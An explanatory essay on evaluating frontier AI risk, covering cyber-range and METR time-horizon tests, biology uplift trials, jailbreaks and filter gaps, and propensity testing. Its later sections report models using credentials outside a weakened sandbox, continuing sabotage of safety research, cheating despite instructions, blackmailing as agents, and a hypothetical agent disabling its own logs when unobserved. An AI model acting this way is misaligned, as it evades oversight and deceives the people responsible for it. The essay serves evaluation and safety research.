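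Evaluators therefore repeat their tests when a model changes, and they add a safety margin. For example, a developer might respond as soon as a model can take over a weakly defended network, rather than waiting until it can take over a well-defended one. Choosing the size of the margin is hard. A developer that took The Last Ones as its warning in April would have had about seven months before AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy in November. That might be enough time to improve a filter, but probably not for hospitals to replace their old software.

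### METR's time horizon

To choose a margin, developers need a scale on which to compare models over time. The percentage score on a fixed test is a poor one, because it can't go above 100%. METR's alternative is the time horizon, which measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains the calculation in three steps:

1. Experts do a large number of tasks, and researchers record how long each task takes them.
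2. The model attempts the tasks, and the researchers fit a curve that gives its chance of success for each length of human time.
3. The researchers find the length at which the curve passes through 50%. That is the model's 50% time horizon.

In METR's original method, the curve has a standard S shape on a logarithmic scale of time. It is possible to write it as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that h is 8 hours and k is 1. The model would then succeed on 80% of tasks that take people 2 hours, 50% of those that take 8 hours and 20% of those that take 32 hours. Its 80% time horizon would be only 2 hours, so it is important to know which figure someone is quoting.

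The hours in an 8-hour horizon measure how long a task takes a person, and the model might finish the same task in ten minutes. The horizon applies only to tasks like the ones in the test, which in METR's case are mostly software tasks.

In March 2025, the best models had a 50% horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it more than triples in six months, so a company that tests its best model only twice a year could be relying on a figure a third of the current one.

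Any single time-horizon estimate is highly uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discusses METR's earlier estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of those it had guessed the human time instead of measuring it.

Such an interval may also leave out some errors. METR treats the average time of the people who completed a task as if it were exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a re-analysis by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times makes the intervals 14% wider. If all the times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Counting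 the people who tried and failed would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time, however, moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so METR's trend looks more reliable than its individual horizons. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

Equal steps on the scale may not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026) re-examined the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were almost no harder for AI systems than shorter ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

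The more basic criticism is that the tasks are too tidy. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam got these horizons by converting scores on another index, so the comparison isn't with METR's own measurements. Still, the conversion probably doesn't explain all of such large gaps, and they are a good reason not to read "27 hours" as "three days of office work". The criticism is weaker for cyberattacks, which resemble METR's checkable tasks more than most office work does, because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked.

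### When the tests run out

A test is saturated when the best models pass nearly all of it. It can then no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one or set an upper limit on what either can do. Similarly, researchers can't estimate a model's 50% time horizon unless it fails enough long tasks. METR (2026) explained in a progress report that most of the tasks behind its original calculation took people 8 hours or less. Those tasks are a poor basis for measuring a model with a 12-hour horizon.

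In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on its capabilities. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had previously tested had failed. It sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on. METR couldn't establish an upper bound and said it would need to develop more hard tasks to get one from testing alone. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR based that judgement on the tests, the trend from earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

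AISI's ranges also became too easy for newer models. After Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in April, AISI built harder networks in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, followed many of the practices security specialists recommend and, unlike the earlier ranges, had no deliberately planted way in. AISI reported the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

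| Model | Runs that took over Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

One of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to Constantin, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

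The result doesn't prove that these models could take over any real company, because the test had no defenders and a mistake in the set-up gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. But Zero Energy can no longer serve as evidence that a model is too weak to attack a secure network, at least for models as capable as these.

The table also shows that one model's complete failure can give very little warning that the next will succeed. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, and the next model on the list always did. A pass-or-fail test can't distinguish a model that gets nowhere from one that fails at the last step, but counting the steps each model completes would help.

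Another response is to update the test. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The new version can distinguish between models again, but it will keep needing new flaws as models improve.

Once a model passes every capability test its developer has, the developer can no longer argue that the model is too weak to cause the harm in question. Any case for safety then has to rest on safeguards or on how the model tends to behave. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached "Critical", the top level of cyber capability in its safety framework. It later gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating.

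### Evidence in place of a ceiling

The simplest substitute is to estimate a new model's abilities from those of its predecessors. Evaluators can do this if the model's results fit the trend in earlier results, as METR found with Mythos 5. The method works only while the trend holds, and the trend can be hard to measure. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI cut the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Over a year, task length would grow almost threefold at the older rate and almost sixfold at the newer one.

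Capability growth has also been hard to forecast. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative. But METR's November figure was 27 hours, close to her original forecast, though it comes from a different set of tasks.

A second source of evidence is what happens inside the company that built the model. For Mythos 5.2, METR combined a task about training a small language model quickly with a questionnaire for Anthropic and an interview with a researcher. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's records in much more depth. This evidence comes from real work, so it avoids the complaint that tests are artificial, but it is harder to interpret. METR wrote that much of the material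 had several plausible explanations. Readers can't easily check the interpretation, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Evaluators can also set harder, more open-ended tasks that models still fail. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. These tests are expensive because people have to judge the answers, and the judges may disagree.

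Failures like these restore a rough upper limit on what a system can do, but only in scenarios that need the missing skill. GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee, yet it took over Zero Energy in every run.

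## Uplift: how much a system helps people who want to do harm

A system adds to the risk from misuse only if it helps people do harm that they couldn't have done as easily without it. Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with the system than with only their other resources, so it depends on what those resources are.

### Choosing a baseline

Suppose evaluators ask four groups of 100 amateurs to take over a practice copy of a hospital's network, and give each group different help. The results, with invented figures, might look like this.

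| Help available | Successes out of 100 | Success with the new model compared with this |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 15 times as high |
| Web search | 10 | 3 times as high |
| Web search and last year's model | 24 | 1.25 times as high |
| Web search and the new model | 30 | – |

All three ratios are correct, but they measure different things. Comparing the model with no help at all exaggerates its effect, because any real attacker can search the web. Trials usually use web search as the baseline, which shows how much AI has added altogether. Last year's model is the fairest baseline for a developer deciding whether to release the new one, as long as criminals could still use the old one. They can if its weights are public, because nobody can take back weights that others have downloaded.

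A developer that compared each new model only with the previous one could miss a large change. If ten releases in a row each multiplied the amateurs' success rate by 1.25, every release would look fairly harmless, but the amateurs' chance of success would rise from 10% to 93%. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic dealt with this by assessing both "marginal" risk, which is what its models add to the risk from other developers' systems, and "absolute" risk, which is what the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices.

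Ratios can also mislead by hiding how many more attempts succeed. A rise from 1 success in 10,000 attempts to 10 in 10,000 is a tenfold uplift, while a rise from 30% to 60% is only twofold. Yet the twofold uplift produces over 300 times as many extra successes per attempt. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio can't be calculated. Mowshowitz worries most about this case, in which AI lets people do things they previously had no reasonable way of doing.

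### How an uplift trial works

The standard way to measure uplift is a randomised controlled trial, the method medical researchers use to test drugs. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of AI help with hands-on biology that could be misused. (LLMs, or large language models, are the models behind chatbots.) The research group Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025.

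A trial measures uplift only for the kind of people it recruits. Active Site wanted beginners, so it advertised around Boston for adults with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and 153 took part. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, with software blocking their access to AI tools. If the volunteers had chosen their own groups, the most enthusiastic might have picked the models, and nobody could have separated the effect of their talent from the effect of the models.

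Researchers can't ethically ask people to make a weapon, so they use a harmless substitute. Active Site chose five tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic code. The tasks included growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that is common in gene therapy and isn't known to cause disease. The volunteers had eight weeks and a fully equipped laboratory, but no teaching apart from safety training and a four-hour introduction to using LLMs.

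Researchers also have to fix the scoring in advance, or they could pick whichever result looked most interesting. Active Site's main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Staff mixed the samples from both groups before testing them, so the testers didn't know which came from people with AI. The team did lower the pass mark for producing the virus after the trial ended, but before the analysts knew who was in which group.

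Trials like this need a lot of people. If *a* of *n* people succeed with the model and *b* of *m* succeed without it, the uplift ratio is (a/n) ÷ (b/m). To get an approximate 95% confidence interval, divide and multiply that ratio by

F = exp(1.96 × √(1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/m))

Suppose 4 of 20 people succeed with the model and 2 of 20 without it. The ratio is 2, but the interval runs from 0.4 to 9.7, so the model might have more than halved the success rate or raised it almost tenfold. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would be 1.2 to 3.3, and the researchers could be fairly confident that the model helped. The terms 1/a and 1/b matter most when successes are rare, so even a large trial can be uninformative if hardly anyone succeeds.

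### What the biology trials found

Early trials assessed written plans. One of the best known is *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), from RAND, a policy research organisation. Small teams acting as attackers planned a biological attack, some with a language model and the internet and others with the internet alone. Experts graded the plans and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in how workable their plans were.

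Anthropic got a different result with a stronger model. In trials for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, people had up to two days to write a plan for obtaining a biological weapon. Those without AI scored 25% on average, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic released the model with stronger safeguards against biological misuse because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. But writing a good plan is only the first step in making a weapon, and the few earlier trials in real laboratories had been small or short.

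In the Active Site trial, 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these success rates is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial turned out to be too small to show whether the models gave any uplift. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

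Other measures mostly favoured the group with AI. In that group, 69% of people succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers also split the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They then pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had fixed in advance. Mid-2025 models most likely gave beginners modest help in the laboratory, and probably didn't triple their chances of success.

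### Good answers and poor laboratory work

The models had looked much stronger on test questions. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, as METR (2026) noted when discussing the trial. Beginners can also do well with AI on tasks done entirely on a computer. In a trial across eight sets of biology problems, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also attempted four of the sets without AI, and the novices with LLMs beat them on three.

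One explanation is that the test questions supply much of the knowledge a beginner lacks. Experts write them in technical language and include the relevant facts, whereas a beginner at the bench may not know what to ask or may not notice that an answer is wrong. Zhang's results partly support this, because the models often scored higher alone than the novices using them did. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a test built on raw laboratory data in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*. The paper makes the related point that many existing tests use charts and images picked for scientific papers, which may leave out the ambiguity of everyday results.

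Another explanation is tacit knowledge, skill that people gain through practice and can't easily put into words. Both groups at Active Site rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, probably because a video can show how to hold an instrument. But tacit knowledge can't be the only explanation, because growing cells depends heavily on it and more than half of the people without AI managed that. Assembling DNA depends more on choosing the right materials, and the models frequently gave wrong answers on that task, even though it seems like something a chatbot could help with.

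Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the volunteers' conversations with the models and confirmed that the advice was often incorrect. They found that 2026 models give more accurate advice, including the right DNA fragments and assembly method where a mid-2025 model had chosen the wrong ones. If poor manual skill had been the only obstacle, better chatbots would have made little difference. But wrong advice was also an obstacle, and developers are steadily fixing it, so the trial's reassuring result may not last.

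The newer evidence makes the 2025 result a poor guide to current models, although it doesn't show how many beginners would now succeed. Even correct advice helps only people who can use it. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 described plans with guessed quantities and errors of scale. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while others carried them forward. Only another laboratory trial could measure the combined effect of the model's advice and the user's skill.

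### Objections to the trials

Volunteers in a trial differ from real attackers. Most of Active Site's volunteers were undergraduates, half of them in biological fields, who earned an hourly wage and worked four hours a day. A terrorist might be less educated but could work for years. Random assignment makes the comparison within the trial fair, but it can't guarantee that the same ratio applies to other people. Developers can partly check this against real cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. These cases involve real offenders, but only those Anthropic caught, and nobody knows how they would have done without the model.

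Beginners may also be the wrong people to study. Someone with training needs less help and is better at spotting a model's mistakes. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that AI agents can let experts test and refine far more designs than before. Anthropic studied trained people in a defensive exercise. Five teams of biologists and LLM experts had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of plant disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, which suggests that the model made up for much of the specialists' advantage. But no team worked without the model, so the exercise didn't measure uplift directly. The closest substitute for a baseline is that seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

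A trial's results are out of date by the time they are published. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out in February 2026, when better models were already available. This problem can't be fully solved, because people need time to learn laboratory work. But a trial can still reveal which obstacles stopped people, and evaluators can then check with little effort whether each new model removes them. Rodriguez and colleagues did essentially this with the wrong advice about DNA.

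Stand-in tasks leave out some of the steps needed to cause harm. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. If the missing steps are hard and AI doesn't help with them, the trial makes the danger look greater than it is. But AI might help most with the missing steps, in which case the trial would make the danger look smaller than it is. Experts who tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic found it very strong at high-level work such as logistics, which a trial with ready-made supplies would hardly measure. Evaluators need to test the missing steps separately to find out which way the result is biased.

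### Measuring the strength of safeguards

Like AISI's cyber tests, uplift trials usually use a version of the model with fewer safeguards than the public one, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. Active Site's volunteers used models without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and Anthropic often tests a "helpful-only" version that isn't trained to refuse. Evaluators then have to work out how much of that help an attacker could get from the public version.

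The safeguards come in layers. The model is trained to refuse some requests, and separate filters check messages as they pass. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 sends requests on certain topics to a less capable model. Other systems scan past conversations for signs of misuse, and staff vet the customers who get access without filters. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products with the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cyber safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. An uplift trial of the model would therefore measure the help available to some Mythos customers much more accurately than the help available to the public through Fable.

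To test the safeguards, developers hire specialists or offer rewards to outsiders who can get past them and obtain harmful help. Such a technique is called a jailbreak. Evaluators record how long it took to find, how much skill it required, and how useful it is. A jailbreak that gets one vague answer is a much smaller problem than what Anthropic calls a "highly effective universal jailbreak", which gets detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field. Evaluators should also record how quickly the developer notices and blocks the jailbreak. Repeating the uplift trial with a guarded model wouldn't be enough, because most beginners would fail to get past the filters, but a single expert could find a jailbreak and publish it for all of them.

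How strong a filter appears depends on who tests it. In October 2026, Anthropic reported on an automated system for attacking its biological weapons filters. Across 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of filters, the system beat the best entry from human bounty hunters in 23 and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests had run for weeks or months. Breaking the filters may take human attackers weeks of skilled work, but an attacker with a similar automated system could be much faster. A developer that had seen only the human results might have told the public that breaking its filters takes weeks.

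Filters also block harmless requests, which puts pressure on developers to weaken them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned at the model's release in June that the safeguards would sometimes do this, and said they were triggered in under 5% of sessions. Two months later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company had cut its biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology. This may have been a good trade, since a filter that blocks thousands of students to stop one criminal also does harm. But after the change, any test of the old filters was only weak evidence of how well the new ones worked.

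### From uplift to residual risk

To estimate the residual risk from misuse, evaluators have to combine the uplift with the strength of the safeguards. In the simplest version, suppose N people attempt the harm each year. With other resources, each has a probability b of succeeding. With the unguarded model, the probability is u, and a share g of the people get that help despite the safeguards. Then

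extra successes per year = N × g × (u − b)

If 1,000 amateurs attacked hospitals, with the earlier success rates of 10% using web search and 30% using the new model, the model without safeguards would lead to 200 extra successful attacks. If only 5% of the amateurs could get past its safeguards, it would lead to 10. If all 1,000 could also use last year's model, with its 24% success rate, access to the new model for that 5% would lead to 3.

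The hardest quantity to estimate is g, the share of amateurs who get past the safeguards. It can rise suddenly, because a published jailbreak could let most people through. If 60% of the amateurs could get past the safeguards for a fifth of the year and 5% for the rest, the average would be 16%, and the extra attacks would rise from 10 to 32. A developer can therefore reduce the risk a lot by closing gaps faster, even if it can't prevent them. The people who get through are also unlikely to be typical. If the 50 who get through are skilled, and the model raises their chance of carrying out an attack from 40% to 80%, there would be 20 extra attacks instead of 10.

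The formula treats the number of people who attempt an attack as fixed, but easier attacks may attract more people. For biological weapons, the link between uplift and harm is even weaker, since an attacker also needs materials, money and the intention to kill. Participants in a study by the Forecasting Research Institute expected that if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely.

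### Eleven months without filters

The value of g also depends on whether the safeguards are switched on. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons filters had not run for eleven months on the platforms where outside workers rate and test its models (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these filters, to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they had around 133 million exchanges with the models. The vendors who employed them also vetted them, and Anthropic acknowledged that many of the vendors couldn't have screened out even a fairly unsophisticated attacker.

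The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have flagged, so nobody was alerted. Effectively all of these 50,000 people could get past the filters. Offering bounties for ways past the filters would not have revealed this problem, because the filters worked well wherever they ran.

Anthropic then had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything the workers had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is good evidence that nobody misused the models openly and often. It is weaker evidence that there was no single careful attacker, because Sonnet 5 might not have flagged the conversation. A random sample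 could also miss such an attacker. If staff had read 3,000 random exchanges and found nothing, as many as 0.1% of all exchanges, or 133,000, could still have been harmful.

Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company reasons that meaningful help with a biological weapon takes repeated use over weeks, and The Next Web notes that most of the workers' conversations were short. Mowshowitz agrees that sustained use is more dangerous but thinks one conversation could matter, since an attacker may be stuck on only one problem. The trials can't settle this disagreement because they measure the effect of having a model for days or weeks, not of getting a single answer.

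Anthropic's February report rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low", but that estimate relied on a safeguard that wasn't then running on those platforms, which the report didn't consider. The company has since raised the rating to "low", and it thinks other gaps of this kind are more likely than it had believed. It had already found another problem on the same platforms, where a few contractors had obtained a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Claude Mythos Preview without its biological filters.

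Developers can look for such gaps by testing safeguards as deployed. They would list every route by which anyone can reach a model, including routes for staff, vendors and exempt customers. On each route that should have filters, they would regularly send a harmless message designed to trigger them, and check that the filter blocks it and the log records it. They should also treat a lack of flags as a warning. Filters that sometimes catch harmless requests should have flagged something in 133 million exchanges, so a count of zero would have been a reason to investigate.

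## Propensity: what a system tends to do, and whether testing reveals it

Propensity matters most when the harm would come from the system's own actions. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) points out that such harm requires the system to attempt something harmful and to succeed. Suppose a hospital puts an AI agent in charge of its backups. If there is a 1% chance each year that the agent tries to switch off the log of its own actions, and a 20% chance that the attempt works, the risk is 0.2% a year. Tests of capabilities and safeguards help to estimate the 20%, but only evidence about propensity can help to estimate the 1%.

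Suppose the agent would switch off the log only if it judged that the hospital was real and nobody was watching. It would pass every test, even across thousands of simulated hospitals. Anthropic accepts that such a model is possible in principle. The model might decide that it couldn't risk getting caught and do nothing noticeably wrong for many months after release, so its clean record would be poor evidence that it was safe. Anthropic thought this very unlikely for models up to Claude Opus 4.6, because it would have expected some earlier, clumsier failures as a warning.

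### Known and unknown, pervasive and context-dependent

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic defines misalignment as a property of a particular computation that a model performs in a particular context. As Mowshowitz relays the definition, a computation is misaligned if it influences the model's output, or plausibly could, and if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's "constitution" (the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave). An agent that is working out how to switch off its log could therefore be misaligned before it has done anything.

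Anthropic then classifies misalignment in two ways. The first is by how widely it occurs. Pervasive misalignment occurs over a broad range of inputs, so it should show up in training or testing, while context-dependent misalignment occurs only under conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. The second is by whether the developer has reason to think the misalignment exists, in which case it is known, and otherwise unknown. The hospital's agent could be misaligned in any of the four resulting ways.

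| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Pervasive** | Testers have seen the agent skip checks on most jobs | The agent skips checks on most jobs, but no test looked for it |
| **Context-dependent** | Testers have seen the agent ignore its limits when a job is impossible | The agent would switch off its log, but only in a real hospital |

Ordinary testing is good at detecting pervasive misalignment. A set of 100 varied tests has a 99.4% chance of catching an agent that misbehaves in 5% of situations, but only a 0.1% chance of catching one that misbehaves in one situation in 100,000. Anthropic is therefore less confident in ruling out unknown context-dependent misalignment than unknown pervasive misalignment.

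Mowshowitz objects that the narrow condition could simply be the model's confidence that nobody is training or testing it. This is a serious problem for the classification, because misalignment can then count as context-dependent and still affect nearly all real use. For example, misalignment that appears only in real hospitals would seem narrow to testers, who never use one, even though the agent's customers work in one every day.

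The source of misbehaviour also determines where evaluators can find evidence of it. If training rewards a model for faking a pass on a software test, the developer can search the training records for evidence. But a model can also pick up bad behaviour from the text it first learned from, which Anthropic believes is the root cause of blackmail by Claude models acting as agents. Records of later training wouldn't reveal a tendency of that kind, so evaluators have to watch what the model does.

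### Staged scenarios

The most direct method of measuring propensity is to create a situation in which misbehaviour would help the model, run it many times, and count how often the model misbehaves. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which covers impossible tasks, honesty, bias in the model's own favour, and publishing harmful content in public software libraries.

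In one of these tests, Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and recorded whether the model used credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier.

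The 3.1% figure is more useful for comparing models on the same test than for predicting how often Mythos 5.2 would break out in ordinary jobs, since few of those offer such an easy way out. The twelvefold fall is far too large for small changes in the scenarios to explain. The 3.1% rate is still not negligible, because a company that gave 1,000 agents a similar opportunity would expect about 31 of them to take it.

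A test's result also depends on where its scenario starts. When AISI tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research, neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 attempted it spontaneously. But when sabotage was already under way, Mythos Preview continued it about twice as often as Opus 4.6, a tendency that a developer testing only for spontaneous sabotage would have missed.

Instructions also affect how a model behaves, so evaluators need to report them along with the rate of cheating. *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, reports that when models were instructed not to cheat on tasks carried out through a computer's screen, Mythos Preview still cheated 3.8% of the time, compared with 31.6% for Opus 4.6.

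### Audits by another model

Writing scenarios by hand is slow, so developers use a second AI model as an auditor. Given a description of the behaviour to look for, the auditor writes the instructions for the model under test, plays the user, and makes up the results when that model tries to use a tool. If one approach fails, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 2,300 of these sessions over about 1,150 scenarios, and gave the model real computer tools inside a sandbox.

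Automated audits cover far more situations than people could, but the auditor mostly looks for what is in the descriptions it was given. Made-up tool results can also contain mistakes, such as a file date that makes no sense, that reveal the test to the model. Using real tools reduces this problem.

### Records of real use

Developers can also monitor real work, which has none of the artificiality of tests. Automated monitors can read through it, subject to the developer's privacy rules, and pass anything suspicious to staff. When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1, it found one class of misbehaviour in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic found no sandbagging, overtly malicious actions or long-term deception.

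After some of its models had reached the internet during tests that should have been offline, Anthropic searched its records for similar cases. A simple scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. Finding the known cases is a good sign that the search worked. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had missed three hacks of real websites until it went back through old records, so a lack of alarms at the time was weak evidence that nothing had gone wrong.

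Monitors also miss some misbehaviour. When AISI used a monitor to look for cheating in its tests, it first tried the monitor on examples that people had found by hand, and it treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. The catch rate on known examples allows a rough correction. If a monitor catches 80% of them and then flags 40 new cases, the true number is probably about 50. The correction fails for kinds of misbehaviour that are missing from the examples, including those that people find hardest to spot.

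### What 3,000 clean tests can rule out

Suppose the hospital's agent passes 3,000 tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the rate at which it would have had a 5% chance of passing them all. For large n, this is about 3/n, so 3,000 clean tests give a bound of about 0.1%. If customers then use the agent ten million times, it could fail as many as 10,000 times. To lower that bound to ten failures, the developer would need three million clean tests.

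Even this is optimistic, because 3,000 tests are rarely independent. If the developer ran 30 scenarios 100 times each, it sampled only 30 situations, and the agent could still fail in nearly 10% of situations.

Repeating a scenario is also useful, because language models choose their words partly at random and can answer the same request differently each time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models trained to refuse them. When each model gave its most predictable answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers collected 10,000 answers to each request, Llama answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once, and Qwen 64%.

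Collecting 10,000 answers to each request is expensive. Angell and colleagues found a cheaper way, which relies on importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating rare events. They change the model's internal activity so that harmful answers become common, and sample from this altered version. They then give each harmful answer a weight, which is the original model's probability of producing it divided by the altered version's. With k samples,

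estimated rate = (sum of the weights of the harmful answers) ÷ k

For example, suppose 100 of 500 answers from the altered version are harmful, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to give each of them. The weights add up to 100 ÷ 2,000 = 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimated rate of 1 harmful answer in 10,000 for the original model. An evaluator who sampled the original model 500 times would probably have seen no harmful answers.

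The method needs access to the model's internals and a reliable way to recognise a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise rate for one request is a poor guide to the rate for another.

### Forecasting from the worst requests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that a model would respond badly to each test request, even when that probability was tiny. In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few requests most likely to produce a bad response, so they studied how the highest such probability rises as the number of requests grows.

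Suppose the worst of 100 test requests has a one in 10⁶ chance of producing a bad answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10⁴ chance. With ten times as many requests, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 requests will have about a one in 460 chance (an exponent of 2.67), and the worst of 100,000 about a one in 60 chance (an exponent of 1.78). A developer could therefore test 1,000 requests that all appear safe and still predict bad answers once the system receives many more.

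To find this pattern in real data, Jones and colleagues turn each probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The researchers take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the number of requests needed to see a score that high. They extend the line to make the forecast. They expect a straight line because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

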